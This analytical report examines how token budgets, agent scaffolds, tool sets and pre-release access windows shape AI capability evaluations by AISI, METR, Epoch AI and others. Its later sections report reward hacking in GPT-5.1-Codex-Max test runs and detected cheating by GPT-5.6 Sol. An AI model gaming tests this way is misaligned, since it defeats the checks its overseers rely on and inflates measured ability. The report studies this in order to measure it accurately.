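An evaluator who knows how long a task takes a human can roughly estimate the token budget it needs. AISI compared human time with the cheapest successful runs and found a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If tokens grow with human time raised to that power, a task that takes a human twice as long needs 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens.

AISI also gives a rule of thumb: thousands of tokens for a task that takes a human a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These token counts rise faster than the exponent implies. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, so an exponent of 1 would multiply the tokens by 60, but going from thousands to millions multiplies them by roughly 1,000. The rule and the exponent would be more consistent if the exponent described human time as a function of tokens, in which case doubling the length of a task would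 multiply the tokens by 2 to 2.7.

Individual tasks can be far from the trend in either direction. GPT-5.5 reliably solved several tasks of more than 8 hours with 2.5 million tokens or fewer, although the rule of thumb suggests that such tasks need many millions. The data leave out tasks that no agent has solved, which may need the most tokens. AISI expects the relation to shift as models improve and has so far tested it only on software and hacking tasks.

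The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network, is among the tests with the largest token budgets. The agent starts with a foothold in a small network that nobody is defending and must complete 32 steps, including stealing passwords, moving between machines and finally copying data out of a protected database. AISI reports that, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens, a later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the 95% intervals are wide (26% to 88% for Mythos Preview and 7% to 65% for GPT-5.5), so the results do not establish which model is better.

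No model has finished with a budget below 30 million tokens, though a more efficient one could. Below that budget, evaluators can still measure progress by counting completed steps. McFadyen and colleagues plotted completed steps against token budget for five models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off early in the attack, Mythos Preview levelled off close to the end, and the other three were still making progress at the largest budgets. For those three, even the results at 100 million tokens are only a lower bound on what they can do.

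### Open problems in mathematics

The budgets described so far are tens of dollars per run. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has allowed much more. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a benchmark of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. An agent must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

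OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in a pre-release version, solved 2 of the 68. Four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

In this run, Astra accidentally received nearly twice its intended budget of $300. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch's software used the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that appeared to reach $300 had really spent between $545 and $572. The extra money let Astra solve a third conjecture, at a cost of $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom removed that solution from the score. The corrected score may be slightly too low, because the agent could see its remaining budget. When it had really spent $300, the display showed only about $160 spent, so it may have planned for a longer run.

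Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, often with a larger budget and changes to the scaffold. Across all attempts, Astra solved 5 of the 68 conjectures. It solved the two from the official run in all ten tries, always for less than $300. It solved the other three in 4 of 10 tries, and each of those successes cost more than $300, with the most expensive at $1,384. Repeating the $300 runs would probably not have solved these three. But the scaffold also changed between attempts, so the larger budget may not be the only reason Astra solved them.

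The official run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, which works out at over $60,000 for each additional solution. Much of the money went on 56 conjectures that Astra attempted two to five times each without success. These failures are weak evidence that Astra can't solve those conjectures, because after three failed attempts the true success rate could still be as high as 63%.

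The budget also has to cover writing the proof in Lean, so an agent may find the right argument and run out of money while formalizing it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) points out that an OpenAI model's solution to an earlier Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI's results page for the benchmark, reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October 2026, many of them from a large release of proofs by OpenAI that month. It is therefore hard to take the failures in Epoch's runs as a sign that the problems were beyond AI. The outside solutions did not follow Epoch's protocol, so we can't tell from them how much a larger budget would have helped Astra.

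### Software projects that take weeks

Epoch AI developed the *MirrorCode* benchmark with METR. In each task, an agent has to rebuild a complete program without seeing its source code. The agent can run the original program and read its documentation and some example tests, but it has no internet access. Its version must produce exactly the same output as the original on all the tests, including hidden ones. Epoch says that many software benchmarks spend only $1 to $10 per task, even on work that would take a human weeks.

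With a larger budget, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics program of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which is strictly a failure under the benchmark's rule. A $10 cap would have stopped such a run after about 4% of the spending.

Even with large budgets, models did not solve every task. One run on one of the largest programs lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. It presumably failed, since The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that no model solved any of the large tasks. Opus 4.7 solved the most tasks overall, at 56%, and models that failed a task still typically passed at least 90% of the tests.

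MirrorCode shows that agents can use very large budgets, but it is weaker evidence about how much each increase improves results. Epoch AI's current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and 7 days per attempt. The original experiments allowed 1 billion tokens on all but the large programs and had no time limit. Epoch AI warns against comparing the two sets of scores because the selection of tasks also changed. The new rules are stricter on time, and a 7-day limit would have ended the 19-day run with most of its work undone.

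Contamination is another concern, because the programs are open source and models have probably seen the original code in training. Memorisation may have helped, but it cannot alone explain the results, since some agents rebuilt programs with no sign of memorisation and failed on others where there were signs of it.

### Where extra tokens do little

In its study with Irregular, AISI notes that METR's results suggest scores may not keep rising at high token budgets on all software tasks. Similarly, on SWE-Bench Pro, raising the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens increased the six models' scores by an average of 0.3 points.

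AISI thinks extra compute helps most where agents can check their own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. This explains why HealthBench scores stay flat as the budget grows, but it does not quite explain the SWE-Bench Pro results, because agents can run code there too. Agents on SWE-Bench Pro may often have wrongly believed they had finished, in which case a larger budget would not help. Without feedback, 92% of SWE-Bench Pro runs stopped because the agent kept submitting essentially the same answer, and only 8% used up their tokens, compared with about a third on TerminalBench.

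The scaffold can also cause a flat curve. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold throughout, and they caution that a different one might have performed better with the same number of tokens.

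## Experiments that vary the scaffold and tools

Scaffolds used to make a large difference to scores on software benchmarks. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects published scores on SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can repair real bugs in software projects. OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o solved 23.2% of the problems with one scaffold and 38.8% with another, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6%. With Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a scaffold of about 100 lines of Python scored 76.8% and a far more elaborate one scored 77.6%. These scores don't prove that scaffolds have stopped mattering, because different teams reported them under different conditions and high scores leave less room for differences. More recent experiments have had mixed results.

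### How scaffolds differ

The simplest common scaffold is ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", the basic agent loop. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests how well agents sort scattered records, the ReAct agent keeps the whole history of the run, including the model's reasoning.

Triframe, which METR developed, makes several model calls for each action. An advisor first suggests a strategy. Several actors then propose actions in parallel, several raters compare the proposals, and the scaffold carries out only the highest-rated one. Triframe therefore has a chance to reject a bad command before running it, which a ReAct agent would discover only by running it, but it uses more tokens per step.

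Claude Code is Anthropic's counterpart to OpenAI's Codex. According to METR, Codex is close to ReAct, with a better tool for editing files. The main agent in Claude Code is also a simple loop, but it can start subagents to search through code or plan the next steps. Both products have much longer prompts than METR's scaffolds, including instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised these products for their own models, while METR has not tuned ReAct or Triframe for any one model family.

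When the history no longer fits in the context window, some scaffolds end the run and others drop the oldest messages. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a scaffold that shortens the history in two stages. When the history fills 60% of the usable window, the scaffold replaces bulky old tool outputs with short placeholders. If the history still reaches 85%, the model under test summarizes the oldest events. The scaffold always keeps the task description and the most recent turns word for word.

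The same scaffold returns error messages to the model like any other result, so the model can correct its command. After five identical calls in a row, the scaffold adds a reminder to try something else, and after eight identical failures it ends the run. When METR ran Claude Code and Codex, it had to add retries for requests that timed out, because a network fault would otherwise have counted against the agent.

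### METR's comparison with Claude Code and Codex

In February 2026, METR tested whether using the developers' own products as scaffolds would raise its time-horizon estimates. It had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. It now measured Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, with a budget of 8 million tokens per run, and GPT-5 in Codex, with a budget of 16 million. METR normally does six runs per task and about 1,000 runs in all for a time-horizon measurement, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

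Neither Claude Code nor Codex significantly outperformed the METR scaffold it was compared with. METR used a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the existing results at random, recalculates both scaffolds' time horizons and counts how often each comes out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so neither was clearly better. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Triframe was therefore probably a little better for GPT-5, but the difference was not significant by the usual standard, which would require Codex to win fewer than 2.5% of the samples.

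These percentages show how confident we can be about which scaffold is better, not how much better it is. Two equally good scaffolds would produce a result near 50%, but a noisy test could also produce one when one scaffold is moderately better. METR concludes only that the products don't make a huge difference. It also found no major improvement in earlier trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4 in Claude Code and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex.

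METR compared Claude Code with ReAct on Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe on GPT-5. In preliminary measurements, each model seemed to do better in that scaffold than in METR's other one, which put the two products at a slight disadvantage. The way METR checked failures favoured the products. It looked for technical faults where Claude Code or Codex had done much worse than its own scaffolds, and rescored correct answers that the grader had rejected over a stray space or line break.

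A budget of 8 million tokens could have hidden an advantage of Claude Code, since its performance had not clearly levelled off by then. METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed. METR did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that may be much better at using Codex, but doubts that it would more than double the horizon. METR also calls its adaptations of Claude Code and Codex rough, and thinks that prompting the agents not to give up early might improve the results moderately.

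Some of the failures suggest that the products performed worse without a human user to respond to them. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by reporting to a nonexistent user and offering to do further work. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once followed a four-step plan to the end, identified its solution as poor at the last step, and submitted it anyway. A human user would probably have asked for another attempt.

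Critics argued in April 2026 that METR's chart had understated the best available systems since Claude Code and Codex came out. They credited these products, rather than better models, with much of the practical progress that software engineers saw in 2025, and said METR had tested neither. A METR researcher replied that METR had tested both, as well as other published scaffolds. The critics corrected their claim, though one still found METR's result surprising.

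The reply confirms that METR ran the test, but the critics also complained about METR's wide confidence intervals, and that complaint applies to the scaffold comparison too. The METR researcher agreed that the intervals are large and that the suite has too few long tasks, and said that the suite could no longer measure Claude Opus 4.6 accurately. If a model solves nearly every task in any scaffold, the suite can't show which scaffold is better. METR's comparison is therefore good evidence against a large effect for two models from 2025, on tasks that an agent completes alone. It is much weaker evidence about newer models or about what a programmer achieves with Claude Code.

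### Cases in which the scaffold changed the score

CORE-Bench gives an agent the code and data from a published scientific paper. The agent has to get the code running and answer questions about the results. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% in CORE-Agent, a scaffold from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton project that runs different models in standard scaffolds. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then tried the model in Claude Code. The HAL team checked his results and reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025) that the score rose to 78%, and to 95% after they corrected grading errors. The scaffold's effect is the rise from 42% to 78%, because the team made the corrections after checking the answers Opus 4.5 gave in Claude Code.

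HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists a single run for each set-up. The scores correspond to 35 of 45 tasks with Claude Code and 19 with CORE-Agent, a gap that chance would very rarely produce. The Claude Code run also cost about half as much, $87 against $169. Results for other Anthropic models are less clear. Claude Code solved six more tasks than CORE-Agent with Sonnet 4 and eight more with Sonnet 4.5, but four fewer with Opus 4.1. With one run each, any of these three differences could be due to chance.

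The contrast is even larger on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with a human. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports the model's results in two scaffolds. The standard scaffold gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter scaffold uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long histories.

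| Reasoning effort | Score, standard scaffold | Score, Provider Adapter | Gap, in points | Cost, standard scaffold | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
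| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The widely quoted figures of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best scores in each scaffold, achieved at different levels of reasoning effort. At the same level, the gap between the scaffolds ranges from about 36 points at maximum effort to just over 80 at low effort. Extra compute cannot explain the gap, because the Provider Adapter cost less at every level. On the games that Astra solved in both scaffolds, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

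Mixing up the two scaffolds can badly distort a comparison between models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many accounts, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which had run in the standard scaffold. Astra scored 62.7% in that scaffold.

OpenAI had already found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, the score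 on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens.

For hacking, the evidence is that GPT-5.5 performed better with compaction on OpenAI's simulated networks. OpenAI attributes this to the long chains of tool use that the tasks require. This result and the one for GPT-5.6 Sol both come from OpenAI's tests of its own models. ARC Prize's independent runs make the general finding more credible, though they used puzzle games rather than networks.

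Models do not always score highest in their developer's own scaffold. In *TxBench-PP* (2026), a benchmark of drug research before human trials, Pi, a small scaffold with only three tools, beat Claude Code by 4.4 percentage points on the same Claude models (95% interval 1.2 to 7.8) and Codex by 5.5 points on the same GPT models (1.2 to 9.8). Codex scored lower partly because it never displayed figures to the model, and some tasks depended on them. The gap between Pi and Claude Code was about as large as the improvement from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7.

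The gap between scaffolds is still much larger for some models. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) ran three models in seven scaffolds on 350 software problems, three times each. Qwen 3.6-flash scored 24.3 points higher in its best scaffold than in its worst. The Hermes Agent scaffold had the highest average with all three models, so at least some of the difference came from scaffold quality rather than fit with a particular model.

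### Taking tools away

Whole products differ in dozens of ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of one tool. To measure that effect, an experimenter has to remove the tool and keep everything else the same.

*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) has 341 tasks in which an agent turns a textbook proof into a computer-checked one in Lean. The agent has a scratch tool for running pieces of Lean code, a search tool for the mathematical library, and a build tool that checks the whole solution. The researchers removed these tools in turn on a fixed set of 72 tasks, with the same budget of $200 per task. They ran the full set-up three times and each of the others once.

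| Tools available | Tasks solved by Gemini 3.7 Flash | Tasks solved by GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| All tools | 36 to 38 | 43 to 44 |
| No scratch tool | 36 | 45 |
| No library search | 35 | 44 |
| No build tool | 24 | 39 |
| Neither scratch nor build tool | 1 | 4 |
| File tools only | 1 | 1 |

Removing only the scratch tool would have made it seem useless, because the agents could still check their code with the build tool. Without either tool, they could not tell whether a proof was correct, and they solved almost nothing. The search tool also had a substitute, since the agents could search the files directly.

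A second test also removed the agent loop. On the 230 tasks with a single gap to fill, GPT-5.6 Sol received all the material in one request and had to answer without tools or revisions. It solved 6, compared with 163 as an agent. An evaluator whose sandbox has a broken compiler could therefore conclude that one of the best models can hardly write Lean.

Fan and colleagues removed tools from a coding agent. Their full set had separate tools for reading, writing, editing and searching files and for fetching web pages, besides a shell called bash, in which the model types ordinary commands. The reduced set kept bash and removed the file, search and web tools. The results on SWE-Bench Verified, a checked set of 500 software problems, depended heavily on the model:

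| Model | Full tool set | Bash only |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one for Nemotron-3 120B. The smallest model kept calling tools that were no longer available, and 66% of its bash-only runs on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench ended that way. The largest model combined several operations in one command and finished the software problems at about half the cost. Mistral-Medium-3.5 ended a third of its bash-only runs on the software problems without editing a single file. On Terminal-Bench, however, it scored higher with bash alone (43.8% against 37.1%), though that difference could be due to chance.

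The file tools also came with safety checks and automatic warnings about errors in Python code, so the test does not isolate the effect of the number of tools. Still, with a reduced tool set, Mistral-Medium-3.5 scored 23 points lower on one benchmark and no lower on another, so evaluators who tried only the second would have missed the problem.

The interface also affects how far a token budget goes. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) found that agents with bash made fewer calls than agents with only specialised tools, and that on a benchmark of office work they used less than half as many tokens for those calls. Browsing is harder to test in this way. Fan and colleagues left out web search because the software problems come from public reports on GitHub, where a search might find the official fix.

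### What could explain the disagreement

Context management is the best-tested explanation of why scaffolds affect scores, and its effect depends on how long the runs are. Fan and colleagues compared scaffolds that managed the history with one that simply stopped when the window was full, using four window sizes. On SWE-Bench Verified, managing the history raised the average success rate by 35.7 percentage points with a 32,000-token window, but by only 2.7 points with a 128,000-token window. Without context management, 79% of runs overflowed the smallest window and 9% overflowed the largest. The agents behaved much the same with and without it until the unmanaged runs stopped. A scaffold without context management therefore puts a hidden limit on run length, whatever token budget the evaluator has set.

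This may explain why METR found so little difference. If every reread token counts, the agent that adds 1,000 tokens to its history each turn uses up a budget of 8 million tokens at about turn 126, when its history contains about 126,000 tokens. That fits in a 200,000-token window, so the way a scaffold shortens long histories would hardly have mattered. A budget of 32 million would allow a history of about 252,000 tokens, which exceeds that window. METR's horizon did not change noticeably at that budget either, but perhaps few runs needed so much.

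Arnal and colleagues counted how many tasks each model had solved before the scaffold first compacted the history, and how many by the end. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 79 to 180, Gemini 3.7 Flash from 96 to 179 and GPT-5.6 Sol from 176 to 201. GPT-6 Astra solved all of its 281 tasks before any compaction. The benefit of compaction therefore varies widely between models on the same tasks.

Astra's result may also help explain the model's gain on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games. If the model can finish hard proofs without compaction, that gain may have come mainly from keeping its reasoning between actions. The standard scaffold discarded that reasoning from the first move, long before the context window was full. OpenAI and ARC Prize both report scores with compaction and retained reasoning turned on together, so the contribution of each is unknown.

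The second explanation is that developers train their models on their own scaffolds. HAL suggested this for the jump on CORE-Bench, and OpenAI says that it trains its models with retained reasoning and summaries, as in its products. Nobody has tested the explanation properly. A proper test would compare two versions of the same model, one trained on the scaffold and one not, and outside evaluators can't make such versions.

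The indirect evidence is mixed. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a study of agents on AI research tasks, ran a GPT model in OpenAI's Codex and in Claude Code, a competitor's product. Average results were better with Codex in two of the four categories and worse in the other two. In *DAR* (2026), which tests reasoning about legal and other rules, three of four Qwen models got their best scores on a numerical task with Claude Code, although Qwen comes from a different developer. Claude Code may simply be a good scaffold for some kinds of work. Arnal and colleagues compared it with their own loop, using Claude Opus 5 in both, and the model solved 218 tasks with Claude Code and 211 with the loop. It solved 20 tasks only with Claude Code and 13 only with the loop, and chance would produce a difference at least this large about 30% of the time. But they had disabled Claude Code's shell, web access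 and subagents, so this was not a test of the full product.

The other suggestion in HAL was that detailed instructions written for weaker models get in the way of stronger ones. Fan and colleagues tested a similar idea by switching off the part of their scaffold that made the agent keep a written plan. Success on SWE-Bench Verified fell from 25.2% to 13.6% for the smallest model and rose slightly for the other three, by amounts that could be chance. Planning still cut costs by about 30% for the two strongest models, mostly by removing repeated checks after the repair. Strong models therefore don't need the help that a weak one does, though this experiment doesn't show that such help seriously harms them. The largest models tested are also well behind Opus 4.5.

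METR's explanation is that Claude Code and Codex are better suited to working with a human user than to working alone, but this remains untested. An experiment could test it by adding a simulated user who reads the agent's report and asks the agent to continue.

### A shared scaffold or one for each model

An evaluator who gives every model the same scaffold can attribute differences in score to the models. *Claw-Eval* (2026) runs 14 models through identical code, with no model-specific prompts or retry rules. It avoids the developers' products because they change between releases, which makes earlier scores impossible to reproduce. It also counts how often the scaffold rejects each model's tool calls, to check whether the common interface favours one developer. The overall rejection rate was 3.3%, and three models from other developers had fewer rejections than Claude Sonnet 4.6.

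The same scaffold can still favour one model over another. Before compaction, Claude Opus 4.8 had solved 150 of the tasks in AutoformBench, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. By the end, DeepSeek had solved 180 and Opus 4.8 still had 150, so a shared scaffold without compaction would have reversed their order. ARC Prize defends its standard scaffold on the grounds that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to manage with a minimal interface. Testing for that is reasonable, but it doesn't measure the most that Astra can do.

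Estimating the most a model can do requires the best scaffold available. Even the developer's own scaffold gives only a lower bound, because someone else may build a better one. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level with a scaffold from Nvidia, which did not make the model.

Building a scaffold for each combination of model and task would come closest to showing a model's maximum performance, but OpenAI considers this impractical for now. ARC Prize has decided to publish both of its scores, clearly labelled. HAL had assumed that one scaffold could work for all models, but began to consider model-specific scaffolds after the result with Opus 4.5.

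Tuning a scaffold on the tasks used to score it would inflate the result. *Claw-SWE-Bench* therefore excludes Meta-Harness, an automatically improved scaffold that had received feedback from the test problems, from its fair comparisons. METR avoids the problem with a separate development set. It tries scaffolds such as ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code and Codex on a small number of tasks, fixes faults unrelated to the model's ability, and then runs the chosen scaffold on the main suite. Its time horizons therefore use the same tasks and scoring but not always the same scaffold. The method depends on the development set resembling the main suite, and the scaffold that performs best on short development tasks may not be the best for runs long enough to need compaction.

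## How much time evaluators get

Some evaluators get only a week with a model. In that time they may want to try several scaffolds before the main test, as METR does, which takes days, and they also have to repeat runs and write the report. Each run has a separate limit on wall-clock time.

### When the clock runs out before the tokens

The agent in the earlier example, which adds 1,000 tokens to its history each turn, would use up a budget of 50 million tokens in about 315 turns. At 30 seconds per turn, that would take a little over two and a half hours. A one-hour limit would stop the run at turn 120, after only 7.3 million tokens. If a busy endpoint doubled the time per turn, the run would stop at turn 60, after 1.8 million tokens, about a quarter as many.

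Some evaluators also limit how long a single command can run. When the American and British government institutes, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), jointly tested OpenAI's o1, US AISI stopped any shell command in its hacking tests after 180 seconds and ended each attempt after 100 messages. A password search that needed ten minutes would have failed however large the token budget, unless the agent split the search up or ran it in the background.

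A developer's rate limit matters most when many runs share one endpoint. A run that uses 50 million tokens in 12 hours needs about 69,000 tokens a minute, so 20 such runs need about 1.4 million. If the endpoint accepts only 500,000 a minute and the runs share them equally, each run takes 33 hours. A 12-hour limit would then stop every run at 18 million tokens. Inspect's working-time measure can exclude time spent waiting from a run's limit, but that time still counts against the evaluators' access window.

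An unreliable endpoint can limit a model's token budget. When METR tested several DeepSeek and Qwen models in 2025, it gave Qwen2.5-72B 2 million tokens per run and had trouble going higher because the connection kept failing. This was the only model in the group that METR thought might benefit substantially from a larger budget.

Missing features can have a similar effect. The endpoint that METR used for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could not return several answers to one request, so METR's scaffold used more tokens for each action. METR raised the budget to 32 million tokens per run, its highest at the time, though the model's performance improved little beyond 5 million.

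### What one full test takes

Five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in AISI's hacking suite make 355 runs, which would cost about $3,600 at AISI's average of about $10 per run, or about $21,000 at its maximum of $60.

Time is harder to get. If each run takes 12 hours and 20 can run at once (both figures are assumptions), an evaluator who needs 18 rounds to complete one pass would take nine days. If the runs averaged three hours, the pass would take just over two days.

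The evaluation takes nine days only if nothing breaks. AISI notes that large budgets require environments that stay stable through long sessions. If a session has a 1% chance of crashing in any given hour, about 11% of 12-hour runs will crash, or about 40 of the 355. Repeating them takes at least another day. If the evaluator finds a fault in the scaffold after the first pass and has to repeat everything, the total is 18 days or more.

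With 26 parallel sessions, one pass would fit into a week. With 60, it would take three days and leave time to fix faults and run everything again. The evaluator can't simply pay for more parallel sessions with an unreleased model, because the developer controls the rate limit.

Running more sessions in parallel doesn't shorten a single run. Under Epoch AI's 72-hour limit, an agent could make only two full consecutive attempts at an Erdős problem in a one-week window. The 19-day MirrorCode run was longer than most recorded access windows.

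### The access windows on record

Developers and evaluators do not consistently publish how long evaluators had access to a model. The blogger miclchen collected the cases with at least an approximate length in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. An AI model did the research and miclchen checked only some of it, so the entries below that rely on this list alone are less certain.

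Other figures come directly from the evaluators and developers, some of them in OpenAI's (2025) system card for GPT-4.5 (the safety report published with the model). CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AISI, and SecureBio is a biosecurity organisation.

| Model and release date | Evaluator | Stated window | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini and o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 12 days and 6 days | miclchen |
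| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | OpenAI |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | One week for most of the work | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks | OpenAI, miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo Research and AISI | Under a week | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | METR |
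| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | miclchen |

The two figures for o3 and o4-mini come from OpenAI's system card and METR's report. They would agree if OpenAI counted working days. AISI received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, a week before the launch, which left five working days. Anthropic described the arrangement as short notice. AISI's three days with Opus 4.6 would have been enough for 120 of the 355 runs in the example above.

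The time given to evaluate GPT-5 comes closest to the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice describes as appropriate for most evaluations. METR received the first version of the model exactly four weeks before its release, though the evaluation took three weeks.

Some reports don't give the length of the evaluators' access. US AISI and UK AISI describe their access to o1 only as limited. METR (2026) lists what OpenAI provided for its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, including the final version of the model, but not how many days METR had. For Opus 4.6, Apollo Research received a first version on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the launch. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that its actual testing time was shorter. The published access periods may therefore not be typical.

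In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days (Chivers, 2025, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that evaluators sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and quotes a current tester who called this reckless.

The time OpenAI gave METR for evaluations grew from 6 days for o1-preview to 7 for GPT-4.5, 15 for o3 and three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The six months for GPT-4 are hard to compare with these figures. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before the launch, but its system card does not specify how long any of them had access, and a campaign of several months can consist of many short tests. The press reports of a decline could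 still be right about other evaluators, since METR was only one of them.

### What gets dropped when time is short

Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones, build a scaffold for the model or repeat failed runs. They can still use existing tests to find obvious weaknesses.

METR had seven days to test GPT-4.5. It ran what OpenAI's system card calls quick experiments, using a scaffold optimized for another model, o1. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR used only simple scaffolds for o3 and o4-mini and expected that more work would raise the scores. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop.

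US AISI and UK AISI adapted their agents to o1, which at first had trouble calling tools and formatting its answers. They ran a small development set, read the results, corrected the prompts and ran the full tests. Some faults remained, so they went back to the development set and ran everything again. They still expected users to find ways to get more out of the model, and said that a longer test would give clearer conclusions.

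Much of METR's two weeks for evaluating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed before it learned that it might need to repeat its tests. METR received an early version on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November it learned that the second version was final. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected that version and that it should ideally repeat its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later, on 14 November. All the published results for the final version come from after the bug notice.

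METR also found seven faulty tasks in its suite, for example because they relied on tools the agent did not have. Excluding them raised the time horizon estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. Repairing and rerunning the tasks would have kept them in the test. METR's comparison with the Codex scaffold was also incomplete because METR could not run Codex on exactly the same tasks.

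Reading transcripts takes staff time, which higher rate limits don't reduce. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an automated monitor searched 385 runs for reward hacking and flagged 27. METR's staff read those 27 and confirmed reward hacking in 14. Counting the 14 as failures lowered the estimated time horizon by about an hour, from 3 hours 48 minutes. At 20 minutes per transcript, reading all 385 would take one person about 128 hours, or more than three working weeks.

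Skipping this step would have changed the estimate far more for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours when counting detected cheating as failure, and at more than 270 hours when counting it as success. METR considers neither figure a robust measurement.

Short windows also make it harder to test the version the public will use. METR's work on GPT-4.5 covered an earlier version. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI gave outside evaluators both early versions and the final candidates, but METR's reported results come from earlier versions. An early version may lack later improvements or have faults that the developer fixes before launch, so its score may not apply to the released model.

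Evaluators can spend little time on a model even when no developer has set a deadline. METR spent only about one workday per model on drawing out the abilities of the DeepSeek and Qwen models, in an evaluation it lists as having no company involvement. A longer access window helps only if the evaluator has enough staff to use it. Charnock and colleagues make this assumption explicit by holding staff numbers constant when they compare short and long windows.

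### Whether longer windows are worth the delay

For a developer, the main drawback of a longer evaluation window is a later release. Charnock and colleagues add that the developer's staff must oversee the evaluation for longer, and that a model can change so much in 20 business days that the results no longer apply to the version the public gets.

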